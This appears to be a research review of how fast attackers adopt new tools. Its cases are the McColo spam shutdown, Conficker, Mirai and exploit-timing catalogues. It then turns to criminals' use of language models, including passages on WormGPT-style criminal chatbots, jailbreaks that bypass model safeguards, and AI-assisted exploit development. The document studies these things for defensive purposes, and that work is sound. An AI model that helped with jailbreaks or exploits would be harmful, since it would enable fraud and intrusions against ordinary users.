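Spam was rising again within two weeks, according to *Spam levels recover* (Martin, 2009), and two large botnets, Rustock and Srizbi, became active again in the last days of November. In December, Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels bounce back* (2008) gave IronPort's estimate that spam was below half of its old level and the security company MessageLabs' estimate of about two-thirds. By 26 January, 76 days after the shutdown, Google's measure of spam had risen 156% since November. If Google measured that rise from the low point, spam was back to about 77% of its former volume.

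Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) puts the full recovery in the second half of March, a little over four months after the shutdown. MessageLabs put it in February, according to eWeek.

If spam had recovered from a 70% drop at a steady rate over four months, the shutdown would have prevented about as much spam as spammers normally sent in six weeks. The benefit to users was probably smaller, because much of the spam that disappeared would never have reached an inbox. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) examined the incoming mail of a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. The kinds of spam that were easiest to block fell most. On some days before the shutdown, the provider rejected 900,000 messages because they were addressed to people who didn't exist; afterwards it rejected about 50,000 a day. Spam from blacklisted senders also fell more than spam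 overall.

The four months are closer to the time an experienced group needs to rebuild after a setback. They aren't an adoption lag for a new tool, because the spammers already had their software and knew how to use it. Google thought some spammers were also changing their methods, either building sturdier botnets that sent less spam or running their botnets below full capacity to avoid exposing a new host. In June 2009 the closure of another host, 3FN, cut spam by only 30%. That fits Google's account, but 3FN may have hosted less of the spam business.

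Defenders could have acted much earlier. Spamhaus, which publishes blacklists, noted that it and others had been warning about McColo for several years. It took years to find someone willing to cut McColo's connection, which was then done in a day.

### Conficker and the unpatched minority

Conficker was a worm (a program that copies itself from one machine to another) that spread through a flaw in Windows. Microsoft patched the flaw on 23 October 2008, outside its usual monthly schedule, because attackers were already using it against a small number of targets. Conficker appeared around 21 November, 29 days after the patch. At first it could infect only computers without the update, but later versions could spread in other ways.

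Computers infected with the Conficker worm looked for instructions at a list of domain names that changed every day. Security researchers worked out the lists in advance and began registering the names before the worm's creators could. On 12 February 2009, 83 days after the worm appeared, Microsoft and a group of internet companies announced a coalition to do this systematically. In early March, about three weeks later, the worm's creators released a version that would generate 50,000 names a day instead of 250.

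The coalition made the botnet much harder to use, but it couldn't repair the infected machines. Two years after the patch, monitors still counted millions of them.

Conficker had no exposure gap if the gap ends when a patch is released, because the patch came out before the worm. If the gap ends when half the targets are patched, it was still short or zero, since most Windows computers probably had the update by early 2009. But there were so many Windows computers that the unpatched minority was enough to form one of the largest botnets on record.

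### Mirai before and after its code became public

Mirai took over cameras, video recorders and home routers that still had their factory passwords, then used them to flood websites with traffic until the sites stopped working. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) tracked its growth with a "network telescope", a block of 4.7 million internet addresses used only for monitoring. Mirai's searches for new devices to infect had a distinctive pattern, so the researchers could count infected devices hour by hour.

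| Date | Event | Days since first infections | Days since code became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2016 | First infections | 0 | – |
| 21 September 2016 | Largest attack on the blog Krebs on Security | 51 | – |
| 30 September 2016 | Source code appears on a public forum | 60 | 0 |
| 21 October 2016 | Attack on Dyn | 81 | 21 |
| 26 November 2016 | A variant starts using a flaw in home routers | 117 | 57 |
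| 28 February 2017 | About 100,000 devices still infected | 211 | 151 |

Mirai spread through devices with default passwords, a weakness that was already well known. In March 2013, 41 months before Mirai's first infections, an anonymous researcher had described Carna, a botnet of about 420,000 such devices. Criminals had also used default passwords to spread BASHLITE, an earlier malware family. Mirai tried a longer list of passwords and searched for devices more efficiently. It infected 64,500 of them in its first 20 hours.

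After the code became public, copies spread fast. Antonakakis and colleagues eventually identified 33 separate groups of control servers. By mid-October, about two weeks after publication, two of the newer groups had overtaken the original botnet, judging by traffic at one large American internet provider. One of these attacked Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and disrupted access to Amazon, Netflix, Twitter and other sites. The attacker was probably aiming at gaming services that used Dyn.

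The 21-day interval calls for some caution because the researchers couldn't prove that a different person ran each group of servers. Another group of servers used a domain that had been active as early as 1 August, so some operators may have had the code before it became public. About 29% of the addresses that attacked Dyn didn't match any device the researchers had seen scanning for Mirai, so other machines may have taken part.

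Defences arrived unevenly. The variant of 26 November helped push infections to a peak of 600,000 devices and caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom, which could update its customers' routers remotely and patched them soon afterwards. By the end of February, the total had dropped to about 100,000. Telefónica Colombia had the largest reduction of any network, 98.5% since September, which suggests that some operators had intervened.

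Most owners of cameras and recorders had no such help. Many devices lacked automatic updates, and manufacturers could not reliably contact their owners. California's law against shared default passwords took effect in January 2020, 39 months after the code was published, and Britain's took effect in April 2024, 91 months after publication. Both laws apply only to products sold after they took effect, so older devices could stay vulnerable until their owners replaced them.

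### Cybercrime as a business

*Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) offers a general explanation of why some cybercrimes grow and others don't. It treats criminals as entrepreneurs, who need an opportunity, the means to exploit it, and then a way to expand. According to a summary on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, criminals can't raise outside investment as ordinary technology companies can, so they have to pay for new tools from their takings.

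The account has six stages, and Mirai offers something for each.

| Stage | Mirai |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | Hundreds of thousands of devices online with factory passwords |
| Barriers to entry | The skill to write the software, until 30 September |
| Pathways to scale | Infected devices automatically search for more |
| Bottlenecks | Low-powered devices that offered few ways to make money |
| Weak defence | Few automatic updates and owners who are hard to reach |
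| Saturation | Rival botnets competing for the same devices |

Two changes during the outbreak are a better test of this explanation than the table, which is easy to fill in when we already know that the crime spread. Each change altered one stage while most of the others stayed the same.

The first was the publication of Mirai's code, which made it easier for new operators to start. If nearly all vulnerable devices were already infected, this should have brought in more operators without adding many infected devices. The measurements fit that prediction. New groups of control servers multiplied, but the number of infected devices stayed roughly between 200,000 and 300,000 until late November. Mirai shut down rival programs on the devices it infected, and some operators attacked each other's servers.

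The router flaw then gave the botnets more targets. Infections rose to 600,000 and fell again once defenders patched the routers, as one would expect if a shortage of targets had been limiting the botnets.

The order of the stages fits Mirai less well. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes the account as a linear curve, with barriers to entry coming before the pathways to scale. Mirai's creators overcame the barrier and infected hundreds of thousands of devices before the publication of the source code lowered it for others. More importantly for a forecaster, the six stages have no durations, so they can help identify what is holding a crime back, such as a shortage of targets, but not how long the obstacle will last.

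### The missing failures

Researchers study Mirai and Conficker because they spread, so estimating adoption lags from famous cases like these makes attackers look faster and more successful than they are. Suppose criminals try 100 new tools over a decade. Five come into wide use, each within two months, and the other 95 never do. The next tool would then have a 95% chance of never coming into wide use, but a historian who studied only the five famous ones would find an adoption lag of two months and might expect the same of the next tool.

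Histories of defence have the same problem. People remember the McColo shutdown because spam fell so sharply afterwards, and a shutdown that barely changed the total would have attracted fewer papers. The average takedown may therefore reduce spam by less than the 70% that Google recorded after McColo.

The Mirai study includes failures because it covers every botnet found during the research. The operators of one group of servers kept adding new passwords to their version of Mirai, yet the group ranked only 19th of 33 by traffic. A history based only on attacks that made the news would have omitted this group.

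Campobasso, Rădulescu and Brons (2023) compared successful criminal forum markets with unsuccessful ones and found that the successful markets resembled each other more than the failures did. A study of tool adoption could include failures in the same way by listing every tool that criminals discussed or sold in a given year, then following each until it spread or disappeared. Until someone does that, the famous cases are best used as evidence of how fast adoption can be.

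### Packaged tools and tools that need skill

The sharpest contrast in these histories is that attackers took far longer to act on a known method than to use a working program. Mirai appeared 41 months after the public learned that default passwords could be used to build a huge botnet. Once Mirai's code was public, new operators overtook the original one in about two weeks.

Attackers who copied existing software needed to invent little more. The group that attacked Dyn had the most traffic of the 33 groups, though it showed no sign of having developed its software over time.

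Hughes and colleagues describe a similar change in cybercrime generally. Criminals first sold each other tools that were hard to use, which created a second market in helping customers run them. Sellers then found it more profitable to package the tool and the help as a service, so buyers needed much less skill. Most cybercrime now relies on such ready-made parts. *Crime is boring* describes how criminals have outsourced the tedious maintenance of these services to poorly paid contractors.

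A packaged attack service can still cost too much for its buyers to make a profit. In 2008, anyone could hire a botnet to send spam, but at nearly $80 per million messages, the service would have cost far more than Storm's pharmacy campaign earned. Kanich and colleagues concluded that profitable spam probably still needed a team able to run the whole operation. Mirai's code, by contrast, was free, and its users needed only a server and some vulnerable devices.

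Forecasters should therefore record the date when someone first demonstrates a new capability and the date when an unskilled person can get a working version for less than the crime would earn them. For Mirai, defenders had more than three years to prepare after the first date and about three weeks after the second.

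## Exploitation records: how soon disclosed software flaws are attacked

Catalogues of exploited software flaws provide thousands of adoption dates, compared with only a few for spam and botnets. Studies of these dates seem to contradict each other. Zero Day Clock's *Independent Reproducibility Guide* reports that the median time to exploit fell from 771 days for flaws from 2018 to zero for those from 2025 and 2026. The guide explains the figures on a public website that many security professionals have endorsed. But Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation and found a median of 298 days among those where the evidence came after disclosure.

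Two other series fall between these. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) uses the security company VulnCheck's catalogue and reports a median of 120 days in 2025 and 80 in the first half of 2026. The incident-response company Mandiant publishes the average time from patch to first attack. According to *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026), that average fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 5 in 2023 and an estimated minus 7 in 2025, which would mean that attacks began, on average, a week before the patch.

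| Source | Count starts | Count stops | Flaws included | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Day Clock | CVE entry published | Usually a catalogue listing | Exploited flaws, by year of CVE number | Median 771 days (2018), 0 (2025) |
| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | Earliest disclosure date | Earliest evidence of exploitation | All years together, only where evidence followed disclosure | Median 298 days |
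| Garrity | CVE entry published | Earliest evidence of exploitation | Flaws added to the catalogue in the period, whatever their age | Median 120 days (2025), 80 (early 2026) |
| xm4ch1ne, on Mandiant's figures | Patch published | First observed exploitation | Flaws Mandiant tracked | Average 63 days (2018–19), −7 (2025) |

Mandiant's average combines attacks before the patch with attacks after it, so it can fall without anyone attacking faster. Suppose zero-day attacks always begin 30 days before the patch and n-day attacks 20 days after it. If the share of exploited flaws that are zero-days rises from 30% to 50%, the average moves from 5 days after the patch to 5 days before it. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy therefore report the two groups separately.

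### New flaws and late attacks

The Zero Day Clock's fall to zero has a different weakness, which is that recent flaws have had less time to be attacked than old ones. Suppose attackers eventually use ten of the flaws published in one month, four of them on day 10 and six after day 700. An observer on day 180 sees only the first four and calculates a median of 10 days, but the median for all ten is more than 700 days. Comparing new flaws at day 180 with old flaws that have their full history would therefore make attackers seem more than 70 times faster, even though nothing had changed.

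The Zero Day Clock's figures passed an audit on 11 May 2026. By then the oldest flaw published in 2026 had been public for about 130 days, so the time to exploit could not be longer than that for any flaw from 2026, while it could be seven or eight years for a flaw from 2018. The 2026 median is also based on only 44 flaws.

The table gives the published figures for selected years. The last two columns come from multiplying the number of flaws by the published percentages.

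| Year of CVE number | Exploited flaws | Median days | Share exploited by publication day | Number by publication day | Number later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 771 | 19% | 52 | 221 |
| 2021 | 486 | 68 | 31% | 151 | 335 |
| 2023 | 505 | 5.3 | 42% | 212 | 293 |
| 2024 | 620 | 0.5 | 48% | 298 | 322 |
| 2025 | 483 | 0 | 54% | 261 | 222 |
| 2026 | 44 | 0 | 68% | 30 | 14 |

The median time from publication to exploitation is zero when more than half of the exploited flaws were attacked on or before publication day. For 2025, the share is slightly above half. If attackers later exploit about 40 more of that year's flaws, it will drop below half and the median will rise above zero.

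Late attacks on that scale are common. VulnCheck added 884 flaws to its catalogue in 2025, according to its *2026 State of Exploitation* (2026). CyberScoop reported that 422 flaws published in 2025 were exploited that year, so the other 462 must have been older. A study of the 2025 flaws alone leaves them out, while Garrity's median of 120 days includes them. VulnCheck's catalogue is also one of the Zero Day Clock's main sources, so much of the gap between zero and 120 days comes from grouping similar records differently.

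### Dates that record something else

For older flaws, the error is in the opposite direction and makes the time to exploit look too long. The US agency CISA opened its catalogue of exploited flaws on 3 November 2021 with 287 entries. If one of those flaws became public on 1 July 2018 and attackers used it the next day, a researcher who took the listing date as the date of first attack would record a time to exploit of 1,221 days. To try to correct for this, the Zero Day Clock uses the dates of published exploit code for flaws from before 2022, but publishing code is a different event from an attack.

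Bonhomme and Dulaunoy traced each of their 3,756 exploitation dates to its source record and found that 2,401 were the day a catalogue listed the flaw. Only 875 were first-hand observations, nearly all from honeypots, which are decoy machines that record attempts to break in. Catalogues also add old cases in bulk, and one imported 324 on 14 October 2023. A total of 1,041 dates fell on days when a catalogue listed or imported a backlog, and the attacks had often begun years earlier.

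The median of 298 days excludes those 1,041 dates but still includes individual entries that a catalogue added late. It also excludes 69 flaws with evidence of exploitation before disclosure, though including them would lower the median only slightly. The true median is therefore probably below 298 days, but the records are not enough to determine how far below.

The starting date can also be wrong. If a vendor announces a flaw on 1 March, attacks begin on 10 March and the CVE entry appears on 15 March, the attacks began nine days after disclosure. A count that starts with the CVE entry gives minus five days and wrongly classes the flaw as a zero-day. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, argues that such cases are frequent. Jericho works on VulnDB, a commercial database that records the actual disclosure date separately. It lists 89 zero-days for 2024, while the Zero Day Clock had 320. Jericho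 has an interest in promoting the paid product and hadn't seen the Clock's raw data, but the gap is large enough that a forecaster shouldn't rely on the Clock's share of zero-days without checking the dates.

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found a similar error in their own data. In one catalogue, 375 missing listing dates had been filled in with the time the CVE entry appeared. When they treated those as real listing dates, the number of flaws "exploited before disclosure" rose from 69 to 157. In most cases, the apparent exploitation came only a fraction of a second before disclosure.

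### Exploit code is not an attack

Some estimates of time to exploit measure how soon someone publishes exploit code. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite a 2020 study by Allen Householder and colleagues, who examined 75,807 flaws and found public exploit code for 3,164. The median time to publication was 2 days and the mean was 91. A small share of very late cases can produce this gap.

Researchers publish exploit code to prove that a flaw is real, help defenders test their systems or gain a reputation, but attackers often don't use it. VulnCheck (2026) found public exploits for more than 10,000 of the flaws published in 2025. Attackers had used 422 of that year's flaws by the end of December, so at most about one in 24 of the flaws with public code had led to a known attack.

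Language models have made published exploit code an even less reliable sign that a flaw is being attacked. VulnCheck reports that much of the AI-generated exploit code doesn't work or is fake. The company's researchers review these publications by hand, and most often reject one because it contains only a write-up or a placeholder, with no exploit code (Peterson, 2026, *Death By 20,000 PoCs*).

Treating published exploit code as evidence of an attack can greatly change estimates of how soon flaws are exploited. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's first measurement, a program labelled entries from a public library of exploit code as attacks, and these entries supplied 40% of all exploitation dates. Correcting this reduced the number of flaws apparently exploited before disclosure from 458 to 86. An earlier version of the Zero Day Clock also counted the day exploit code appeared on GitHub, according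 to its own description of its method at the time.

The introduction to Microsoft's 2026 Digital Defense Report, which covers July 2025 to June 2026, says AI has shortened the security cycle "from days to minutes", but doesn't define the cycle there (Microsoft, 2026). News coverage focused on a median of less than 24 hours. Blake (2026) calls this an exploitation window in the headline, *AI Exploitation Window Now Under 24 Hours, Microsoft Finds*, but describes it as the time from a flaw's discovery to its "weaponization". Discovery may come long before disclosure, and weaponisation usually means that working attack code exists, whether or not anyone has used it. On that description, the figure doesn't show that attackers use a typical flaw within a day of its disclosure, and it isn't directly comparable with VulnCheck's 80 days.

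### What the corrected records show

The simplest way to compare old and new flaws fairly is to track each one for the same length of time after publication. A researcher can count how many flaws attackers use within, say, 31 days and ignore any later attacks.

In the first half of 2026, by Garrity's count, attackers used about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication. The figures were 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025, presumably also for half-years, since Garrity groups flaws that way. The 2026 count may rise if catalogues add more early attacks, but so far there is no sign of acceleration.

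The share of newly catalogued flaws that attackers had used by publication day was 23.6% in 2024, about 29% in 2025 and 23.4% in the first half of 2026, so it shows no steady trend either. These shares are much lower than the Zero Day Clock's because they include old flaws that attackers first used in those years.

The fall in VulnCheck's median from 120 to 80 days is some evidence that attackers got faster. But VulnCheck counted 45% more new flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, so attackers also had more new flaws to choose from. If they just picked from what was available, the typical exploited flaw would have been younger even if nobody was working faster.

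There is better evidence for a change around 2023. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, repeated the Zero Day Clock's calculation with the European Union's vulnerability database, using the dates when exploited flaws entered the catalogue. The median fell from 24 days for flaws published in 2022 to 5 days for those published in 2023. CISA's catalogue was already running in both years, and by July 2026 the flaws from both years had been public for at least two and a half years, so neither a late start to the catalogue nor late attacks not yet recorded can easily explain the whole drop. However, CISA may have become quicker at listing flaws. The European data don't provide an independent check on this, because 99.8% of the entries also appear in CISA's catalogue.

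Google has recorded a more recent rise. Greig (2026) reports that the company's threat analysts counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August 2026, or about 18 a month, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or about 11 a month. The shorter period left less time for disclosed flaws to be attacked, so the true increase may be larger. Google attributes the rise mainly to attacks on flaws that already had patches.

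VulnCheck's count held steady while Google's rose, and the difference is hard to explain fully. Google's total includes July and August, when disclosures passed 10,000 a month. The counts also cover different attacks. A third of the flaws in VulnCheck's count for early 2026 were in content management systems such as WordPress, often in small add-ons, whereas Google's much smaller total suggests a narrower selection. Attackers could have become quicker to attack the products Google watches most closely without changing the overall number much.

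Attackers are well known to exploit some flaws before or within days of disclosure and to keep finding uses for others years later, so a single median describes neither group well. The evidence above does not support the claim that the time to exploit has fallen from two years to zero.

### How many flaws attackers use

Attackers exploit very few disclosed flaws, and speed matters only for those. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another count, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, about twice its total of 48,150 for 2025. According to VulnCheck, the share exploited has been stable at about 1.4%.

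Garrity defines this share as the number of flaws newly recorded as exploited in a period, whatever their age, divided by the number of new CVE entries in that period. It peaked at 2.7% in the second half of 2023 and had fallen to 1.4% by the first half of 2026. The share doesn't measure the chance that a flaw published today will be attacked, because it counts many old flaws and leaves out many new ones that will be exploited later. By the end of 2025, attackers had exploited about 1% of the flaws published that year.

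The number of exploited flaws can rise even as their share of new entries falls. In the first half of 2026, the number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10% from the previous half-year, but the number of new entries rose much faster. If the share stays stable, the number of exploited flaws grows in step with the number of entries. If 1.4% applied to all 100,222 entries, attackers would have started using about 1,400 flaws by mid-November, compared with 884 in all of 2025.

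APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) lists several reasons besides AI for the growth in CVE entries: the organisations that issue CVE numbers have been clearing backlogs, GitHub has published more security advisories, and many open-source projects are getting sustained scrutiny for the first time. If these sources add mostly minor flaws in obscure software, the share of flaws that are exploited will fall even if the risk to a typical company stays the same.

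This small minority of flaws still causes considerable harm. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites a 2025 report by the telecoms company Verizon in which 20% of breaches began with an exploited flaw. In Mandiant's investigations, the figure was 33% of the cases where investigators could identify how the attacker got in. Most breaches began in other ways, such as stolen passwords or phishing, so finding more flaws won't necessarily produce a matching increase in breaches.

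A company that could identify in advance the minority of flaws that attackers exploit would have much less to patch urgently. Microsoft researchers Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) found in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* that attacks concentrate on a small group of flaws with large effects. They recommend ranking flaws by the likelihood of exploitation, the exposure of the affected system and the damage an attack could do. But the usual scores may be poor guides. In the European data that Mayoral-Vilches analysed, nearly half of the flaws that attackers used fastest had received a low score for the probability of exploitation.

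### Fixing and installing

Vendors usually release a fix within weeks of disclosure, and often at the same time. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy could determine whether disclosure or the first fix came first for 525 exploited flaws. For 160 of these (about 30%), the fix came on or before the day of disclosure. For the other 365, the fix came a median of 13.3 days after disclosure, and a quarter took more than 42 days.

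These figures come from a small and unusual sample of software. Only 15.7% of the exploited flaws had a dated fix in any public record, and most of those fixes came from Microsoft or Red Hat, which distributes Linux software. Red Hat often packages software that other people write, so its fix may appear months after the original one. Flaws without a dated fix may still have been fixed, since many records list a repaired version without giving its release date.

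When attackers exploit a flaw before a fix exists, the fix typically follows in just over a week. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites research in which zero-days stayed unpatched for a median of 9 days and a mean of 34 after someone detected the attack. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found 59 flaws whose first recorded fix came after the first evidence of exploitation, with a median gap of 7.6 days. Of these, 49 had a fix within 30 days, and three took more than 90.

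Installing patches takes much longer. xm4ch1ne reports that organisations take roughly 48 to 76 days to deal with serious flaws in websites and programming interfaces, and finds no improvement over the years. By comparison, a CISA directive that Garrity describes recommends patching in as little as three days when attackers are already using a flaw and the affected system is exposed.

xm4ch1ne concludes that attackers overtook defenders in about 2020, when Mandiant's average time to exploit fell below the time organisations took to install fixes. This comparison is somewhat unfair to defenders. The attackers' average covers only the flaws they chose to use, while the defenders' figure covers serious flaws in general, nearly all of which attackers leave alone. A company that patches exploited flaws in a week and everything else in three months could look slow on average and still be fairly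 safe.

But an organisation that really does take 48 days to patch every serious flaw would be too late for all of the roughly 200 that attackers used within 31 days of disclosure in early 2026. Cutting its delay to 20 days would protect it against some of those attacks, but not against flaws that attackers use on the first day. For those, it needs defences that work without a patch, such as keeping the vulnerable system off the public internet.

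The last systems to get a patch may stay exposed for years. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's data, a quarter of the exploitation dates that follow disclosure do so by more than 1,316 days, or about three and a half years. Late listings account for some of these, but the Symantec attack data also show long reuse of old exploits, and criminals would have little reason to keep using old flaws if nearly everyone had installed the fixes.

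More disclosures can lengthen these delays even if vendors and administrators work as fast as before. A company that can install fixes for 50 flaws a month keeps up when 40 are disclosed in its software each month. If disclosures double to 80, it falls behind by 30 a month and has 360 flaws waiting after a year. Pesoli and colleagues expect a similar problem for software maintainers. AI makes it easy to produce reports of possible flaws, but people still have to check the reports, write repairs and release them, and many open-source projects have few people to do this.

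### How much of the change is due to AI

AI has clearly increased the number of flaws that people find and disclose. The evidence that it has made attacks faster is much weaker.

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the growth in 2026 to people using AI tools to search for flaws, though the causes that APNIC lists also contributed. Garrity found that attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 flaws whose discovery was credited to AI, which is close to the rate for all flaws in the same period. Many of the 1,061 were only recently disclosed, so the share may rise.

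The timing suggests that AI was not the main cause of the faster attacks in the Zero Day Clock's series. The median time to attack had already fallen from 771 days to 68 for flaws from 2021, and attackers would have used half of those by early March 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The next large drop was for flaws from 2023. Mayoral-Vilches, who argues that AI agents have made existing security rules obsolete, accepts that most of the decline came before such agents were widely used.

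By 2024, AI could plausibly speed up attacks on known flaws. In April of that year, researchers gave an agent built on GPT-4 the public descriptions of 15 flaws, and it exploited 87% of them. Without the descriptions, it exploited 7%. Such a tool would help attackers most in the days just after disclosure, when the description is public but few people have installed the fix. Google's report of more attacks on already patched flaws in 2026 is consistent with this.

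Google's analysts are cautious about the cause, calling it "possible" that attackers find it easier to use language models to compare patches and announcements than to discover new zero-days. Their main example is a flaw in software from the company BeyondTrust. An AI research agent discovered the flaw, one group of attackers was using it within four days of disclosure, and five more were using it within a week. The case shows that AI discovered a flaw that attackers wanted, but it gives no evidence that the attackers used AI.

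In at least one more direct case, a criminal group used an AI model to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw and planned to use it on a large scale, Google said in May 2026. Google found the flaw and worked with the vendor before the attack could happen, according to The Next Web. The case shows that criminals have access to models capable of this work, but it doesn't show how many similar attacks have succeeded.

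Catalogues of exploited flaws can't fill that gap because they rarely record which tools attackers used. If AI doubled the speed of a few gangs and the rest didn't change, VulnCheck's count of early attacks might hardly move. A sudden rise in that count would be good evidence that attackers had become faster, provided the catalogues kept the same methods and defenders patched at the same pace over that period. Investigators would still need evidence from the attacks themselves to attribute the speedup to AI.

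## Forum posts and malicious emails: criminals' use of language models

Criminals' forum posts about AI and the AI-written emails they send are more direct evidence of how they use it, but the two sources seem to conflict. Hughes and colleagues studied criminal forums from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 until December 2025 and found little evidence that language models had disrupted cybercrime. But Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, estimated that by April 2025 models were writing at least 51% of the spam in their data.

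### What forum members do with AI

The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre maintains CrimeBB, a database of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. Hughes and colleagues searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model", and kept every thread with at least one matching post. Of the 808,526 threads they found, 97,895 had begun since November 2022.

Many of these threads have little to do with AI, because words like "model" have other uses and one passing mention was enough to include a thread. The researchers therefore ran a topic model, which groups texts with similar meanings. It produced 122 topics, including messages welcoming new members, and the researchers judged 11 to be about AI. Those topics never had more than 100 threads in a month.

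That count is too low, because the program left out any thread it couldn't place in a group of at least ten. On six boards devoted to AI, it left out 43.7% of threads. If it missed the same share elsewhere, the true number would be about 1.8 times as high, which is still small for a collection of this size.

Two of the researchers also read a sample of 3,203 threads. They chose 300 at random and another 300 from across the topics, and a language model picked the other 2,603 as relevant to AI-assisted coding. About 80% of the model's picks were relevant, but a researcher who read only those might have concluded that criminals used AI mainly to write code, when the other samples contained uses that were far more common.

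Forum members mostly used language models to make money from large numbers of nearly worthless items. They filled websites with machine-written articles to climb Google's search rankings and earn advertising income, ran social media bots, and sold hastily made e-books. Some romance scammers used models to keep up conversations with more victims at once, and others used them to make more convincing pictures and voices for a few victims. Because each item earned so little, criminals had automated many of these schemes long before ChatGPT. Even with language models, they did much of the copying, editing and checking by hand, and some schemes brought in only a few hundred dollars a week.

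Novices gained little from chatbots. Experienced programmers said chatbots saved them time, much as they do in ordinary software jobs, but beginners couldn't tell when the code was wrong and didn't know how to ask for a fix. Beginners also had less need for chatbot-written code, because forums already offer ready-made attack scripts. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of a forum member using a language model to discover a new software flaw, and no market for AI agents that would run a botnet or launder the proceeds.

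### Criminal chatbots and safeguards

From 2023, sellers advertised chatbots made for crime, such as WormGPT, which they claimed would answer any question. Hughes and colleagues found many requests for free access to these products but hardly any reports of success with them. People claiming to be the developers of one such chatbot later admitted that users could get everything it offered from ChatGPT with a well-known trick.

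Interest in criminal chatbots declined from early 2024, and forum members turned to "jailbreaks", prompts that bypass a mainstream model's safeguards. By late 2024 these had become harder to find, and they usually worked for a week at most. A jailbreak for an open-weight model keeps working, because the developer can't change a copy already downloaded. But members found open-weight models slower and much less useful than commercial ones.

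Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards slow misuse even though a determined person can get round them. A fraudster who has to find a new jailbreak every week can't easily build a large business on jailbreaks. Safeguards on a public model therefore lengthen the adoption lag after the access lag has ended. That effect depends on open-weight models remaining worse than commercial ones. The Australian warning about cheap open-weight models that reproduce many of Mythos's techniques suggests that criminals now have better alternatives than in 2025, at least for finding flaws.

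Prices could help measure this effect. In 2023 one forum member was selling fake nude images of women for a dollar each, using an AI system the seller claimed to have built with partners. Sellers can charge for such images only while customers can't easily make them themselves, so Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking the price as a rough indicator of how well safeguards work. A falling price could also mean more competition among sellers, so it wouldn't necessarily show that safeguards had weakened.

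AI has also hurt some criminal businesses. Operators of spam websites complained that Google's AI summaries were taking their visitors, and responded by publishing even more machine-written pages. Some romance scammers thought they were losing victims to companion chatbots, while the remaining victims had grown warier of automated messages. A few advised going back to personal conversation and charging more for it. Criminals in these trades may therefore adopt AI heavily and still earn less than before.

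### The trial stage

Hughes and colleagues looked mainly at open forums. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, had access to more exclusive ones through Flare Systems, a company that monitors criminal sites. Their search returned 12,707 threads from January to July 2025, of which they kept 163. These contained 2,264 messages from 1,661 contributors on 21 forums, some of which admit members only by invitation or after vetting. They rated about 32% of the conversations as technically expert and 40% as showing no more skill than ordinary chatbot use.

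Dupont and colleagues interpret these threads using the theory of how innovations spread that the sociologist Everett Rogers developed in the 1960s. In this theory, a potential user first hears of an innovation, then forms an opinion of it, tries it and decides whether to adopt it. Those who adopt it start using it and later confirm or reverse their decision. Innovators, whom Rogers put at about 2.5% of the population, adopt first, followed by early adopters (13.5%), an early majority, a late majority and laggards. The total number of users follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

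According to the theory, people also adopt an innovation sooner if its advantage is clear, it suits their existing habits, it is simple and easy to try, and they can see it working for others. Criminals can easily try a chatbot, but they have trouble seeing whether it works for anyone else, because fraudsters with a profitable method have good reason to keep quiet about it and sellers exaggerate. Members of the 21 forums discussed 27 criminal AI products, 21 of them only once or twice. Experienced members dismissed several as scams or as ChatGPT with a jailbreak.

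Fear of exposure slows criminals down too. Forum members warned each other that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperate with the police, and that a tool made by another criminal might secretly copy whatever its users stole. Running a model at home avoids both risks, but several members thought the results were too poor for serious work. Dupont and colleagues conclude that in early 2025 criminals were still at a stage of "experimental curiosity", with a small core of innovators debating which tools to use and what to use them for.

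A sample of 163 threads can't show where criminals stand on Rogers's adoption curve, because nobody knows how many potential users there are or how many have quietly started using the tools. The sample also excludes threads about making sexual images of people without their consent, which Dupont and colleagues considered peripheral to their question. The forum seller's price list suggests that this use had already gone well beyond curiosity by 2023.

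Dupont and colleagues also propose that police use these doubts to slow adoption, for instance by discrediting sellers or flooding the forums with worthless tools. If this worked, it would lengthen the attacker lag with little harm to legitimate users. It would also make the forums less reliable for researchers, who already can't tell how many posts come from police and security analysts posing as criminals.

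### Three looks by Sophos

The security company Sophos has surveyed criminal forums repeatedly, which gives some idea of change over time. In November 2023 its researchers found ten chatbots advertised for crime and much scepticism. A year later, Sophos' *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)* reported only three new ones. One had a broken download link, another was unfinished, and the third was a security-testing tool publicly available on GitHub.

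AI was still a minor topic in that second survey. One large Russian-language forum had fewer than 150 posts about language models in a year, compared with more than 1,000 about cryptocurrency and over 600 threads in its section for buying and selling access to other people's networks. But Sophos noticed a small change among spammers. One member was advertising a commercial spamming service that used ChatGPT, and another was giving away a bulk-mailing program with a built-in language model. The program's developer said it could generate different text for each email it sent.

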